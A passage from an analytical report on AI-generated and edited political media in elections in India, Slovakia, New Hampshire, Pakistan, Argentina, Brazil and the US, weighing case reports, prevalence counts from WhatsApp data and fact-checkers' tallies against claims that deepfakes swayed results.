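The false endorsements by film stars favoured Congress. In a 30-second video of Aamir Khan and a 41-second video of Ranveer Singh, each actor appeared to complain that Modi had broken his promises, according to The Star's *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* (2024). Both videos ended with the Congress symbol and a slogan asking for votes. Together they had more than half a million views in about a week, or about one for every 2,000 electors. Khan complained to the Mumbai police. Reuters journalists could not find out who had made the clips, according to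 The Daily Star's *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries*, although WIRED found official Congress accounts sharing such endorsements.

Three more clones appeared just before Delhi voted on 25 May. Two, including the one of Sudhir Chaudhary, used news anchors' cloned voices to report that Mahabal Mishra, the Aam Aadmi Party's candidate in West Delhi, was ahead in the polls. According to Rebelo, a Facebook page called West Delhi Welfare Society spent about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees ($55 to $60) promoting each one. Mishra lost by about 199,000 votes. The third was a "leaked" phone call between Swati Maliwal, a member of parliament who had accused an aide of Kejriwal of assaulting her, and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee, a critic of the BJP. One X post of the call had over 91,600 views, and Rebelo saw no correction attached to it.

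Jadoun, who had begun political work by supplying authorised clones, told WIRED he had received more than 250 requests for unauthorised ones. He told Rebelo that he stopped taking political work after the second phase of voting because of what parties were asking for, and that the parties could easily make such clips themselves.

### The Amit Shah video

The best-known "deepfake" of the election was probably made without AI. In late April 2024 a video spread in which Amit Shah, the home minister and Modi's closest ally, seemed to promise to end reservation, the system of quotas in education and government jobs for Dalits, tribal groups and other disadvantaged castes. Congress had been telling voters that the BJP would do this if it won more than 400 seats. Congress's branch in the state of Jharkhand posted the clip as a speech from the current campaign.

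BOOM (2024), an Indian fact-checking outlet, traced the clip to a speech Shah gave in Telangana on 23 April 2023, which a local television channel had put on YouTube. In the original, he promised to end a quota for Muslims and give that right to the state's disadvantaged castes and tribes. The forger removed the words about Muslims and moved the names of the other groups into the gap. All the sounds in the key sentence were Shah's own. The clip is a cheapfake, since anyone could have made it with ordinary editing software.

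*The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024) reports that Shah himself said a rival had used AI. Police arrested one member of Congress and one of the Aam Aadmi Party. The Week called the clip a "deep fake" in its headline, *Amit Shah plays original clip to counter his deep fake video* (2024), while describing Shah playing the original and the doctored version side by side. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which gathers news reports, the entry *Delhi court grants bail in Amit Shah deepfake video case* (2024) takes the presence of a deepfake as a sign that an AI system was involved. This treats a journalist's choice of word as evidence of AI, and any list of incidents that relies on press reports can repeat the mistake.

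The video also had more of the features of an effective fake than any of the voice clones. It repeated a charge that voters were already hearing and showed a minister saying it in his own voice. Any effect it had on votes could not be attributed to AI.

### Sorting the clips by purpose

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India about how AI was used in the two countries' 2024 elections. The 37 in India included fact-checkers, journalists and lawyers, and also consultants, influencers and technologists who made the material. The researchers classified clips of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the clip promoted or attacked the politician. They used "deepfake" only for clips that were both hidden and derogatory, which is narrower than the usual meaning. A hidden, promotional clip that the politician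 had approved was an "auth fake". Obvious clips were "soft fakes" if they flattered the politician and "deep roasts" if they mocked them.

The Indian clips described above fall into the scheme unevenly.

| Clip | AI use | Portrayal | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karunanidhi's speeches | Labelled | Promotional | Soft fake, though serious and authorised |
| Personal calls in candidates' voices | Hidden | Promotional | Auth fake |
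| Gandhi's oath | Unlabelled but plain from the caption | Promotional | Soft fake |
| Kamal Nath's promises | Hidden | Derogatory | Deepfake |
| Maliwal and Rathee's call | Hidden | Derogatory | Deepfake |
| Film stars' endorsements | Hidden | Hostile to Modi, not to the stars | No clear category |
| News anchors' poll reports | Hidden | Promotional, without consent | No clear category |
| Shah's speech on quotas | None | Derogatory | Cheapfake |

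The film stars and anchors are hard to place because the forger used one person's credibility to help or harm another, and the scheme covers only the person portrayed. A clone the candidate has approved can also deceive, because a voter may think he rang in person. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation that works with video, made this objection to WIRED and argued that a voter's delight does not excuse the deception.

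Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people and often deliberately made the use of AI obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an image of a candidate look like a cartoon so that nobody could mistake it for a photograph. He said viewers who liked the message "do not care whether the image is real". Creators also feared prosecution and losing clients. An influencer who had been arrested became more careful about his facts, and several founders of AI firms said they had turned down unethical work.

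On this account, deepfakes were scarce because they carried social risks, and people with reputations to lose avoided them. This runs against the common explanation that deepfakes were hard to make or distribute. The interviewees got around the safeguards in commercial software by running open models on their own computers, and campaigns could pay influencers or message voters directly on WhatsApp. The hidden attacks that did appear clustered in short periods when facts were in dispute, such as the legal silence before a vote.

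The interviews probably make the people behind the clips seem more harmless than they were. The researchers interviewed people in India in June 2024, after the voting, and paid them $100 to $400. A consultant speaking to academics, in some cases under his own name, had good reason to describe his work as honest persuasion, and whoever forged Aamir Khan's voice was unlikely to agree to an interview. The interviews are therefore much stronger evidence about the trade in authorised clips than about the forgers.

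### Indian state elections in 2025 and 2026

In Bihar, a poor northern state with nearly 75 million voters, campaign suppliers said voice cloning in local dialects was their product most in demand, according to Briefly's *Cheap and powerful AI campaigns target voters in India*. They generated the speech with ElevenLabs and wrote the scripts with chatbots. One supplier called cloning "a real game changer". Suppliers had made similar claims in 2024, but by their account the languages had since become more local.

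Parties in Tamil Nadu began to use AI versions of their rivals' dead leaders. In September 2025 the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), which the film star Vijay had founded the year before, released an AI video of C. N. Annadurai, the founder of the DMK, who died in 1969. NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'* describes him criticising the DMK and endorsing Vijay. The DMK, which had been playing speeches by a synthetic Karunanidhi for two years, denounced the video as a deepfake. Its complaint had some merit, because it had consented to the use of Karunanidhi but nobody had asked it about Annadurai. News Arena's *DMK slams 'cheap tactic' after AI-Annadurai 'endorses' Vijay* (2025) points out that Annadurai did not mention the AIADMK, which left Vijay free to ally with it later.

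AI material had become routine by the time Tamil Nadu voted on 23 April 2026. Parties commissioned AI songs and staffed "digital war-rooms" aimed at first-time voters, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* (2026). South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* reported that Nayagam's firm was making films about the history of the Vanniyars, a large caste community, for the party that represents them. Fact-checkers often caught simpler fakes. Fact Crescendo's *2026 Tamil Nadu Assembly Election* found old footage with new captions, including a video of seized cash that users linked to a friend of Stalin's son.

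The TVK won 108 of the 234 seats, the DMK 59 and the AIADMK 47, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026). Only the DMK and AIADMK had governed Tamil Nadu since 1967. Sarkar and Sundaram, in *Making of a Digital Hero*, treat the result as a sign that AI and social media had reshaped Tamil politics. But the DMK and AIADMK were also using AI, and had started earlier. Vijay was one of the most famous men in the state before he founded the TVK, and voters in neighbouring Kerala and in West Bengal voted out their governments at the same time. Showing that the clips affected the result would require separating their effect from that of Vijay's fame.

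Assam, in the north-east, has the best-documented case of hostile AI material from these elections. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) summarises a study by the Netherlands-based DAHRD foundation, which found at least 432 AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and early April 2026. The posts had more than 45 million views, 40.2 million of them from one Instagram account, Politooons. Many attacked Gaurav Gogoi, the Congress leader in the state. Some showed him reciting Pakistan's national anthem, and others put him beside Pakistan's army chief.

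Gogoi lost his seat in Jorhat. Rizwan concludes that nobody can establish with certainty whether the posts contributed. The view count, for example, includes repeat views and viewers outside Assam, so it does not show how many people in Jorhat saw the posts. Gogoi's party was also running against the governing BJP, which won 102 of the 126 seats with its allies, so he may well have lost even without the posts.

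### Slovakia, September 2023

Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023 is the one people most often cite as decided by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, as a legal silence on campaigning began, an audio clip spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, two voices discussed how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. One sounded like Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the other like Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. Šimečka and Tódová immediately denied that the conversation had happened, and fact-checkers at AFP found signs that the clip was AI-generated. Another fake imitated Šimečka proposing to raise the price of beer.

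The timing was damaging because the pre-election silence limited how the media and politicians could reply. No reliable figure exists for how many people heard the clip. Progressive Slovakia finished second with 18.0% of the vote. Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won 22.9%, and Fico returned to office. Foreign newspapers soon asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung.

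The polls weaken the case for an effect, which rests on the order of events: the race was close, the clip appeared, and its target lost. Smer had led in most surveys for months. In the final week the two parties were roughly level, at around 18% to 20% each, and a few polls put Progressive Slovakia slightly ahead. If the clip had frightened voters away from Šimečka, the damage should have appeared mainly in his own party's share. But Progressive Slovakia finished at or a little below its polling, while Smer finished several points above its own.

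Smer's extra votes are more likely to have come from Republika's supporters than from the clip. Republika, a far-right party, had been polling well above the 5% needed to enter parliament, but it finished with 4.75%. Some of its supporters probably moved to Fico, whose positions on Ukraine and migration were close to theirs, when he seemed to have a chance of winning. The exit polls are also evidence against the clip's influence. They put Progressive Slovakia first, in one case by 23.5% to 21.9%. The people who answered had already voted, so the clip could not explain the difference between their answers and the official count. Pollsters were reaching too few Smer voters, or too few who would admit it, and the surveys before the election may have had the same fault.

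Smer won by about 148,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. To decide first place by itself, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer within two days, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Šimečka's party. If the clip had instead kept Progressive Slovakia's supporters at home, it would have had to affect twice as many people.

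Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024, argued that the attention to AI had obscured older causes. Slovaks had unusually low trust in their institutions, pro-Russian disinformation had circulated for years, and politicians spread false claims. Many people in such a country would have been ready to believe a clip about a rigged election, but they were also the least likely to have been voting for a liberal party. An effect of a fraction of a percentage point is still possible, but nobody ran a survey before and after the clip that could detect one.

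### New Hampshire, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats answered phone calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. The voice said "malarkey", a favourite word of his, and told them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out.

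Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted he was behind the robocalls that imitated Biden's voice. Phillips's campaign said it had not known about the calls. Kramer had paid Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about the dangers of AI.

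The legal consequences were larger than the electoral ones. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that an existing law restricting calls with artificial voices covers AI clones. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had refused to recognise it.

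The state's law covers attempts to deter voters, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had stayed at home, and no evidence emerged of how many did. The maximum effect on the result is easier to estimate than in Slovakia. Biden was not on the ballot, so his supporters had to write in his name, but he still won about 64% of the vote and beat Phillips by roughly 55,000 votes. Even if each of the 25,000 calls had reached a different Biden supporter and persuaded them all not to vote, he would still have won comfortably.

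### Pakistan, Buenos Aires and the American midterms

Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, campaigned for the election of 8 February 2024 from a prison cell. Al Jazeera reported that he passed written notes to his lawyers, and his party used ElevenLabs' software to turn them into speeches in his voice. The party played one at an online rally in December 2023, which drew millions of views even though users reported disrupted internet service. It released another after the vote to claim victory. The party disclosed that the voice was AI-made. Candidates loyal to Khan, who had to stand as independents, won more seats than any party. Commentators gave much of the credit to his online campaign, which included the cloned speeches. Anger at his imprisonment is another obvious explanation, and voters could have read the same notes as text. The clone may have mattered most by making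 an absent leader seem present, but nobody tested the speeches against a written version.

On the evening of 17 May 2025, hours before Buenos Aires elected half its city legislature, X accounts supporting President Javier Milei shared a fake video aimed at voters of PRO, the party of former president Mauricio Macri. In it, Macri seemed to announce that PRO was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and to ask people to vote for Milei's candidate, Manuel Adorni. PRO complained to the city's electoral tribunal, which ordered X to remove the posts. Adorni won with 30.1% of the vote, ahead of Leandro Santoro with 27.4% and Lospennato with 15.9%.

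The video cannot explain why Lospennato lost, since she was 14 points behind. It is harder to rule out that the video decided who came first, because its message was that her voters should switch to Adorni, who won by less than three points. For the video to have put him ahead, about one in seven people who had planned to vote for Lospennato would have had to see it, believe it and switch overnight. That is unlikely, but less so than the shift that the claim about New Hampshire would require.

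American parties openly used cloned voices well before the midterm elections of November 2026. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, saying that every day of a government shutdown "gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but never on camera. A month later the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican seeking a Senate seat in Georgia, released a clip of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff saying a line he had never spoken, about having seen farms only on Instagram. Both clips came out about a year before the vote, so Schumer and Ossoff had far longer to respond than Šimečka or Macri did. Schumer was not a candidate in 2026, so he had no election result in which an effect could be measured.

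### Who claims that a clip worked

Most claims that synthetic media affected an election come from people with something to gain. Suppliers use them to attract clients, and a defeated party can blame a forger for its loss. Mogra was a partial exception. Although he had a commercial interest in AI campaigning, he told Al Jazeera that personalised AI messages would quickly lose their appeal as voters got used to them, just as people had stopped reading most of their WhatsApp groups.

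Case reports also over-represent clips that somebody noticed, such as fakes that celebrities complained about and campaigns whose makers wanted publicity. Journalists would not have reported a forged voice note that stayed within one caste association's WhatsApp group, or a campaign that paid for a million calls and got nothing for them. Missing the private clips makes synthetic media look rarer than it was, and missing the failed campaigns makes it look more effective. Adding more cases of the same kind does not correct either error.

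## Counts of synthetic media among the messages voters received

Case reports cannot show how common cloned voices and AI videos were among the messages voters received. That requires counting both the synthetic items and everything else in the same set of messages. For India's 2024 election, the best such figures come from Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*. They estimated that about 1.1% of the images in WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh were AI-generated, and few of those were about politics. Because they counted only images, their figure is a poor guide to how common cloned voices were.

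### What 3,547 people's WhatsApp groups contained

Uttar Pradesh, a mostly Hindi-speaking state of more than 220 million people, elects 80 of the 543 members of the Lok Sabha. Chauchard and Garimella recruited 3,547 people in nine of its districts, sampling to cover different parts of the population. These volunteers donated messages through WhatsApp Explorer, the researchers' own tool. The donations covered about 6,500 groups and 5.5 million messages, including 2.1 million images, sent between March and July 2024. That period includes all of the voting and several weeks before and after it.

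The 2.1 million images were too many to review by hand, so the researchers drew a random 10%, or about 210,000. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that can interpret pictures, flagged images that might be AI-made. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then checked the flagged images, and human experts reviewed 3,158 of them. AI-made images made up 0.7% of the sample, or roughly 1,500 pictures. The experts therefore seem to have rejected about half of the images they reviewed, and a count that relied on software alone would have been about twice as high.

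*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, by Nemani and Garimella, appears to describe the same collection, although it gives different totals (3,127 donors and 4,818 groups) and a different period (April to September). Survey teams visited 100 urban and rural locations, which the researchers had picked to match the state's mix of ages, religions and castes. About a tenth of the groups were openly political. The rest belonged to families, workplaces, religious organisations, village councils and the like, yet about 16% of the messages the researchers analysed were political. A count restricted to political groups would have missed much of the political content people saw.

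People who donated their messages may differ from those who refused, and checking can't rule this out. A figure from Hindi-speaking districts also can't be applied to Tamil Nadu or Telangana, where parties and their suppliers made heavy use of cloned voices.

### Correcting for the images the filter missed

Some AI-made images got past the first filter, so 0.7% is too low. The correction uses recall, the share of truly synthetic items that a method catches. The share the researchers detected equals the true share multiplied by recall, and rearranging gives:

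prevalence = detected share ÷ recall

Chauchard and Garimella's corrected figure of 1.1% implies that the filter has a recall of about 0.64, since 0.7% ÷ 0.64 is about 1.1%. At that rate, 10,000 images from these groups would include about 110 made by AI, of which the filter would detect about 70 and miss about 40.

The researchers measured the filter's recall by running it on an outside collection of images of known origin and by auditing a portion of the images it had discarded from their own sample. The resulting 95% interval for prevalence runs from 0.9% to 1.8%, corresponding to recall of about 0.78 and 0.39 respectively. The interval extends further upwards than downwards because prevalence is calculated by dividing by recall. If recall were 0.84 instead of 0.64, prevalence would fall to about 0.8%, but if it were 0.44, prevalence would rise to 1.6%.

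Recall also depended heavily on which program had made the image. The filter caught 98% of images from Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator from 2023, but only 49% of those from FLUX.1, a newer and more photorealistic one. The filter detects synthetic images only by visible signs, such as waxy skin, a glossy finish, garbled lettering or a hand with too many fingers, so it misses more of the realistic images, which have fewer of these signs.

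An auditor who checks the discarded images for fakes finds only those she can recognise. A fake that fools both her and the filter counts as a genuine photograph in both the sample and the audit, so the correction does not account for it. Chauchard and Garimella therefore treat 1.1% as a lower bound.

The 0.7% figure is unlikely to be a large underestimate. None of the images in the sample came from FLUX.1, which was released in August 2024, after the last donated message. Even if the filter had caught only 49% of the AI images in the groups, as it did with FLUX.1's, prevalence would have been about 1.4% (0.7 ÷ 0.49). For AI to have made one image in ten, the filter would have had to miss 93 of every 100 AI images.

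### Greetings, gods and a few party images

Of the AI images, 67% were phatic, meaning that people sent them to keep in touch rather than to convey information. Typical examples were good-morning pictures, festival wishes and images of gods. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, 3.1% were partisan and about 1% were hateful. The hateful images repeated familiar themes such as "Love Jihad", a conspiracy theory that Muslim men court Hindu women to convert them. Misinformation was rare and consisted mainly of false health claims and pictures of impossibly grand public works.

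If 1.1% of images were AI-made and 3.7% of those were political, then about four images in every 10,000 were both. The donated groups held an average of roughly 590 images per donor over the whole period, or six or seven AI images per donor and one political AI image for every four donors. Some people belonged to several party groups and saw far more, but the typical donor probably saw no political AI images.

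The filter may well have missed a larger share of political fakes than of greetings, because forgers want political fakes to look real. If it caught 98% of the harmless images and only 49% of the political ones, the best and worst rates the researchers measured, the political share of AI images would rise from 3.7% to about 7%. That is still below the 16% of WhatsApp messages generally that were political.

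Only about 45 of the AI images were partisan, and 84% of those favoured the BJP. Consistent with this, AI images in general were about twice as concentrated in religious groups and in groups supporting the BJP or Hindutva (Hindu nationalism) as would be expected from the mix of groups. Daepp and colleagues also saw Indian influencers portray Modi with religious symbols or exaggerated muscles. Chauchard and Garimella conclude that AI images reflected the BJP's existing dominance on WhatsApp and did little to change it.

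AI images were also less likely than other images to carry WhatsApp's "Forwarded many times" label. Chauchard and Garimella suggest that the images' synthetic look puts people off, but the subject of the pictures could explain the difference just as well. In Nemani and Garimella's data, 0.67% of greeting images carried the label, compared with 1.43% of political images and 5.67% of violent ones. Most AI images were greetings or something similar, so they would have been forwarded less even if nobody minded how they looked. Comparing AI greetings with ordinary greetings would separate the two explanations.

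*The Meme Is the Message* (2024) examined 239,526 Instagram images from the US presidential election. Synthetic images did not get more engagement in general, but those made into memes did. The format and humor seem to have mattered more than the use of AI.

Chauchard and Garimella offer several reasons why there was so little political AI material: the tools were awkward to use, cheapfakes cost less and persuaded better, and audiences distrusted glossy pictures. People who made political clips gave Daepp and colleagues another reason, that deepfakes carried too much social and legal risk. A count can establish that the material was rare, but not which of these reasons explain it.

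### The earlier figure of 1% for viral messages

Before the large study, the same research programme produced a smaller count that journalists often cite as evidence about the election. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an early draft, Garimella collected more than a million items from about 400 users in three villages. The team examined by hand the roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "Forwarded many times" and found that fewer than a dozen, or less than 0.6%, were AI-made. The version that Tech Policy Press reports covered 500 users and 1,858 viral messages and put the share at 1%, or about 19 messages.

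The draft's messages date from August to October 2023, more than five months before voting began, so they show what circulated in the run-up to the campaign, when voice tools for Indian languages were also less developed. With only 19 cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.6%.

Some of the AI items could mislead. Users shared computer-generated pictures as photographs of a new railway station in Ayodhya, where Modi was about to open a vast Hindu temple. Another image showed Modi's face as a supposed natural phenomenon in Fiji. In one video, a muscular Hindu monk recited hateful remarks about Muslims, with a lip-sync program moving his mouth. Garimella noted that the maker of such a video still had to produce the image, voice and music separately.

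This 1% and the later 1.1% don't confirm each other, because they are shares of different things. Garimella looked only at viral messages, of every type, reasoning that anything that spread widely would turn up among them. Chauchard and Garimella looked at all images, viral or not, and most of theirs were greetings that few people forwarded. In both counts, AI items were scarce next to ordinary falsehoods. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, found that about 13% of images in public political groups before the 2019 election were known misinformation, though those groups were far more political than the ones that volunteers donated.

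### Fact-checkers' shares

The other figure that appears in nearly every account of the 2024 election, 2%, comes from Shakti, a Google-funded project in which more than 300 journalists from about 50 newsrooms shared and translated fact-checks. Syed Nazakat, whose company DataLEADS coordinated the project, told Enock Nyariki of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, that 86% of the content the project checked was visual and 2% was AI-generated. Shakti produced more than 6,600 fact-checks in three months. If the 2% applies to all of them, about 130 covered AI-generated content. The number of separate clips was probably lower, since several members could check the same one.

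Two Indian fact-checking teams, BOOM (Jacob, 2024, *2024 Elections Report*) and Logically Facts (2024), sorted their own election fact-checks and published the totals.

| Source | Period in 2024 | Election fact-checks | AI-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakti, in Nyariki | April to June | over 6,600 | about 130 | 2% |
| BOOM, in Jacob | 1 March to 31 May | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
| Logically Facts | 1 February to 4 June | 224 | 8 | 3.6% |

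In both of the smaller sets, about 43% of the fact-checks concerned old or unrelated footage that someone had passed off as new.

The denominator of these shares is the number of claims that journalists chose to check. Logically Facts warns that its editorial criteria shape the set and may distort the picture. Fact-checkers may give AI more attention than its numbers deserve, because a fake Aamir Khan makes a better story than a mislabelled riot video. They may also miss AI content, because they see little of what passes through private groups, can't expose a clone that they take for a real recording, and have no reason to check a good-morning picture. Shakti's 2% is therefore the share of fakes among suspect claims, while the 1.1% from Uttar Pradesh is the share of AI pictures, mostly harmless, among all pictures, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

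The language of the fact-checks also makes regional-language clones hard to count. Nazakat said that about 60% of Shakti's stories were in regional languages, but also that most fact-checkers published in Hindi or English and that partner newspapers translated their work. Much of the 60% must reflect the language of publication rather than that of the original fake. A Tamil newspaper that translated a story about a Hindi clip would have added to the regional total.

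The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024), written with DataLEADS, attributes the low count partly to language. It argues that deepfake tools were largely limited to English and Hindi and that India's diversity acted as a "natural barrier". This explanation, like a similar one from Mayank Vatsa, fits polished video better than audio, since one supplier was already selling AI calls in Telugu in 2023. Fact-checkers who work mainly in Hindi and English would also find fewer fakes in Odia or Kannada even if there were many, so their counts cannot show that language limited the number of fakes.

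The counts can be checked against what experts had forecast. Vatsa's department in Jodhpur had built a deepfake detector and expected to process between 50,000 and 100,000 deepfakes during the election. It processed 800 to 1,000 over three months, according to Jacob. Both figures cover only what people sent to the department, and the forecast was at least 50 times too high.

News coverage is a weaker basis for counting. Dhanuraj and colleagues searched 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024 and identified 62 cases of AI use, including translation and personalised messages to voters as well as deception. The ratio of cases to articles is meaningless because one case can produce a hundred articles and thousands of clips can go unreported.

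### Cloned voices, which the image count leaves out

Of BOOM's 12 AI fact-checks during the campaign, nine concerned voice clones and three deepfake video. In one of the nine, Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and an opponent of the BJP, seemed to sing a song built on "Jai Shri Ram", a Hindu chant that BJP supporters use as a slogan. In another, Rahul Gandhi seemed to resign from Congress. A study that examined only images could not have detected either voice clone.

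Voice clones were also the most common type over the whole of 2024, though their lead was less clear. BOOM counted 108 AI-related fact-checks that year, of which 41 involved voice clones, 39 images and 28 deepfakes. Only 12 of the 108 were about the general election, while 14 were about investment scams and 12 about false health cures. Many of the scams and false cures used the cloned voices of businessmen, film stars and news presenters.

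The Deepfakes Analysis Unit heard more of this material than anyone else who has reported on it. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations, opened the unit in March 2024 with a WhatsApp tipline where anyone could send a suspicious recording. The unit accepted audio and video but excluded images, the reverse of Chauchard and Garimella's choice. By the end of the election it had reviewed hundreds of different files, most of them videos. ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections*, an article from the unit, reports that videos with synthetic soundtracks outnumbered full deepfakes. Their makers laid an AI voice over genuine footage of an actor, businessman or politician, and sometimes altered the lips to match.

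Two newspaper accounts of the tipline seem to contradict each other, probably because of how the unit running it defined a cheapfake. Singh (2024), in *How is WhatsApp's tipline helping combat deepfakes in India*, reported that most of the manipulated items were videos in which AI had changed what a person was saying. In Interaksyon's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, Pamposh Raina, the head of the unit, said that most of what people flagged was made with simple methods, not AI tools. The unit classed a video as a cheapfake if it used real footage edited with basic software, even when the voice was cloned. Under the definitions used here, the same video would be a deepfake. Readers told that 2024 had "cheapfakes, not deepfakes" may therefore underestimate how many of the videos had synthetic voices.

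Researchers cannot estimate from the tipline's files what share of the messages voters received was synthetic, because nobody knows how many messages the tipline's users received, and people send in only what they already doubt. They have no reason to send in a voice clone that sounds entirely natural. The tipline's automated replies worked in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, so speakers of Bengali or Marathi had to use a second language.

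The unit's own procedure would also have missed some clones, because it sent a file to forensic specialists only if at least three detection tools pointed to AI. This rule protects genuine recordings from false accusations but lowers recall, particularly for audio. The unit found that tools often failed on synthetic speech, especially when it was mixed with music or background noise. As with the images, the missed fakes were probably not a random selection, since a forger who adds crowd noise to hide a clone's flaws also makes it harder for the tools to detect.

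Researchers can, in principle, count cloned voices in donated messages. Garimella's draft covered audio, text, images and video, and his team found fewer than a dozen AI-generated items of any type among 2,000. But people had to judge the recordings by ear, and he didn't measure how many synthetic voices they would have recognised.

Doing the same for millions of messages requires software that can process audio, which was expensive in 2025. Nemani and Garimella studied the topics of text, image and video messages and were not looking for fakes. They sent the viral videos to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that could process sound and pictures together. This was too expensive for the other videos, so they used a model that processed one frame per second and no audio. Searching for fakes with that second model would miss real footage with a cloned voice, the type of clip the tipline received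 most.

The gap matters more because political videos were forwarded more widely than political images or texts. Nemani and Garimella found that 10.3% of political videos carried the "Forwarded many times" label, against 1.4% of political images and 1.1% of political texts. Images are the easiest WhatsApp messages to count, but they are a poor proxy for the messages with the largest audiences.

Cloned voices were probably uncommon among the messages voters received, but the evidence is thinner than for images. BOOM's journalists were looking for fakes and had detectors, yet only nine of their 258 election fact-checks (3.5%) involved cloned voices. The share among all messages must have been much smaller, unless the journalists and detectors missed the great majority of clones.

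### Brazil's tally in 2026

The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa counted AI-made items during the country's 2026 election campaign. Its count had reached 920 by the first round in early October and 1,423 by the runoff later that month. Of these items, 54% had no label identifying them as AI-made. The total appears to be a large increase from 2024, when BOOM published 12 AI fact-checks and Logically Facts published eight.

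A tally of synthetic media does not measure prevalence because it has no total to divide by. If Brazilians had posted 100,000 election images and videos over the campaign, 1,423 would be 1.4% of them. If they had posted 10 million, it would be 0.014%. In the Uttar Pradesh study, an estimated 1.1% of 2.1 million images were AI-generated, or about 23,000. Chauchard and Garimella could have truthfully reported that 23,000 AI images had circulated in a few thousand people's WhatsApp groups, which would have given a very different impression. A tally also gives a clip with ten views the same weight as one with ten million.

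The number of items found also depends on how hard people look. BOOM and Logically Facts checked claims of every type and noted which ones involved AI. Lupa set out to collect AI material, so its count also includes items that a fact-checker would never need to debunk. Its tally grew by 503, more than a third of the final total, in the three weeks or so between the two rounds. A contest narrowed to two candidates may well produce more attacks, but public interest in a tracker also brings it more tips.

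The share of unlabelled items is easier to interpret because it has a denominator, the items Lupa found. Labelled AI clips are easy to find, but someone has to suspect an unlabelled one before it can be counted, so the share probably understates the problem. An unlabelled item need not be deceptive, though. A clip of a politician riding a dinosaur, for example, is obviously AI-made.

Showing growth requires using the same method at two dates. BOOM's counts come close, with 97 AI-related fact-checks in 2023 and 108 in 2024, an 11% increase in a year with a general election. But the totals depend on what its staff had time to check, and they end in 2024, before the large improvements in voice and video tools of 2025 and 2026.

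American campaigns offer better evidence. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. It includes material made without AI, so it can estimate AI's share of the total as well as whether a campaign used AI at all. Use of AI rose over the period, and so did failure to disclose it. The study covers only what campaigns published, which leaves out anonymous forgers, and it does not include audio.

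Taken with Lupa's tally and the falling cost of the tools, this makes it very likely that people are producing much more political synthetic media than they did in 2024. Its share of the messages voters receive may not have grown, however, because the supply of ordinary messages is vast and may be growing too. Repeating the Uttar Pradesh data donation at the next election, with the same sampling and with audio included, would be the most direct way to find out.

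Even a repeat study could mislead if researchers reused the old correction for recall. Suppose the second study again detected AI in 0.7% of images, but newer generators had reduced the filter's recall from 0.64 to 0.49. The true share would have risen from 1.1% to 1.4%. Researchers would have to measure recall again for each study, against the image generators and voice tools in use that year.

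## Controlled experiments on belief and voting intention

Counts suggest that few voters in Uttar Pradesh received much political synthetic media in 2024, but measuring how a cloned voice affects the people who hear it requires experiments. Researchers usually assign people at random to a fake video of a politician, the same words as audio, the same words as text, or no fake. They then ask participants whether they think the event happened, how they feel about the politician and sometimes whether they would vote for that person.

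Comparing a deepfake with no fake measures the effect of the false story, but isolating what the synthetic voice or face adds requires comparing it with the same story in text. A deepfake can harm a politician without doing more damage than a written lie would.

No experiment appears to have played Indian voters a cloned voice in an Indian language. The evidence comes mainly from the United States, Ireland, the Netherlands and Austria.

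### The same scandal as video, audio and text

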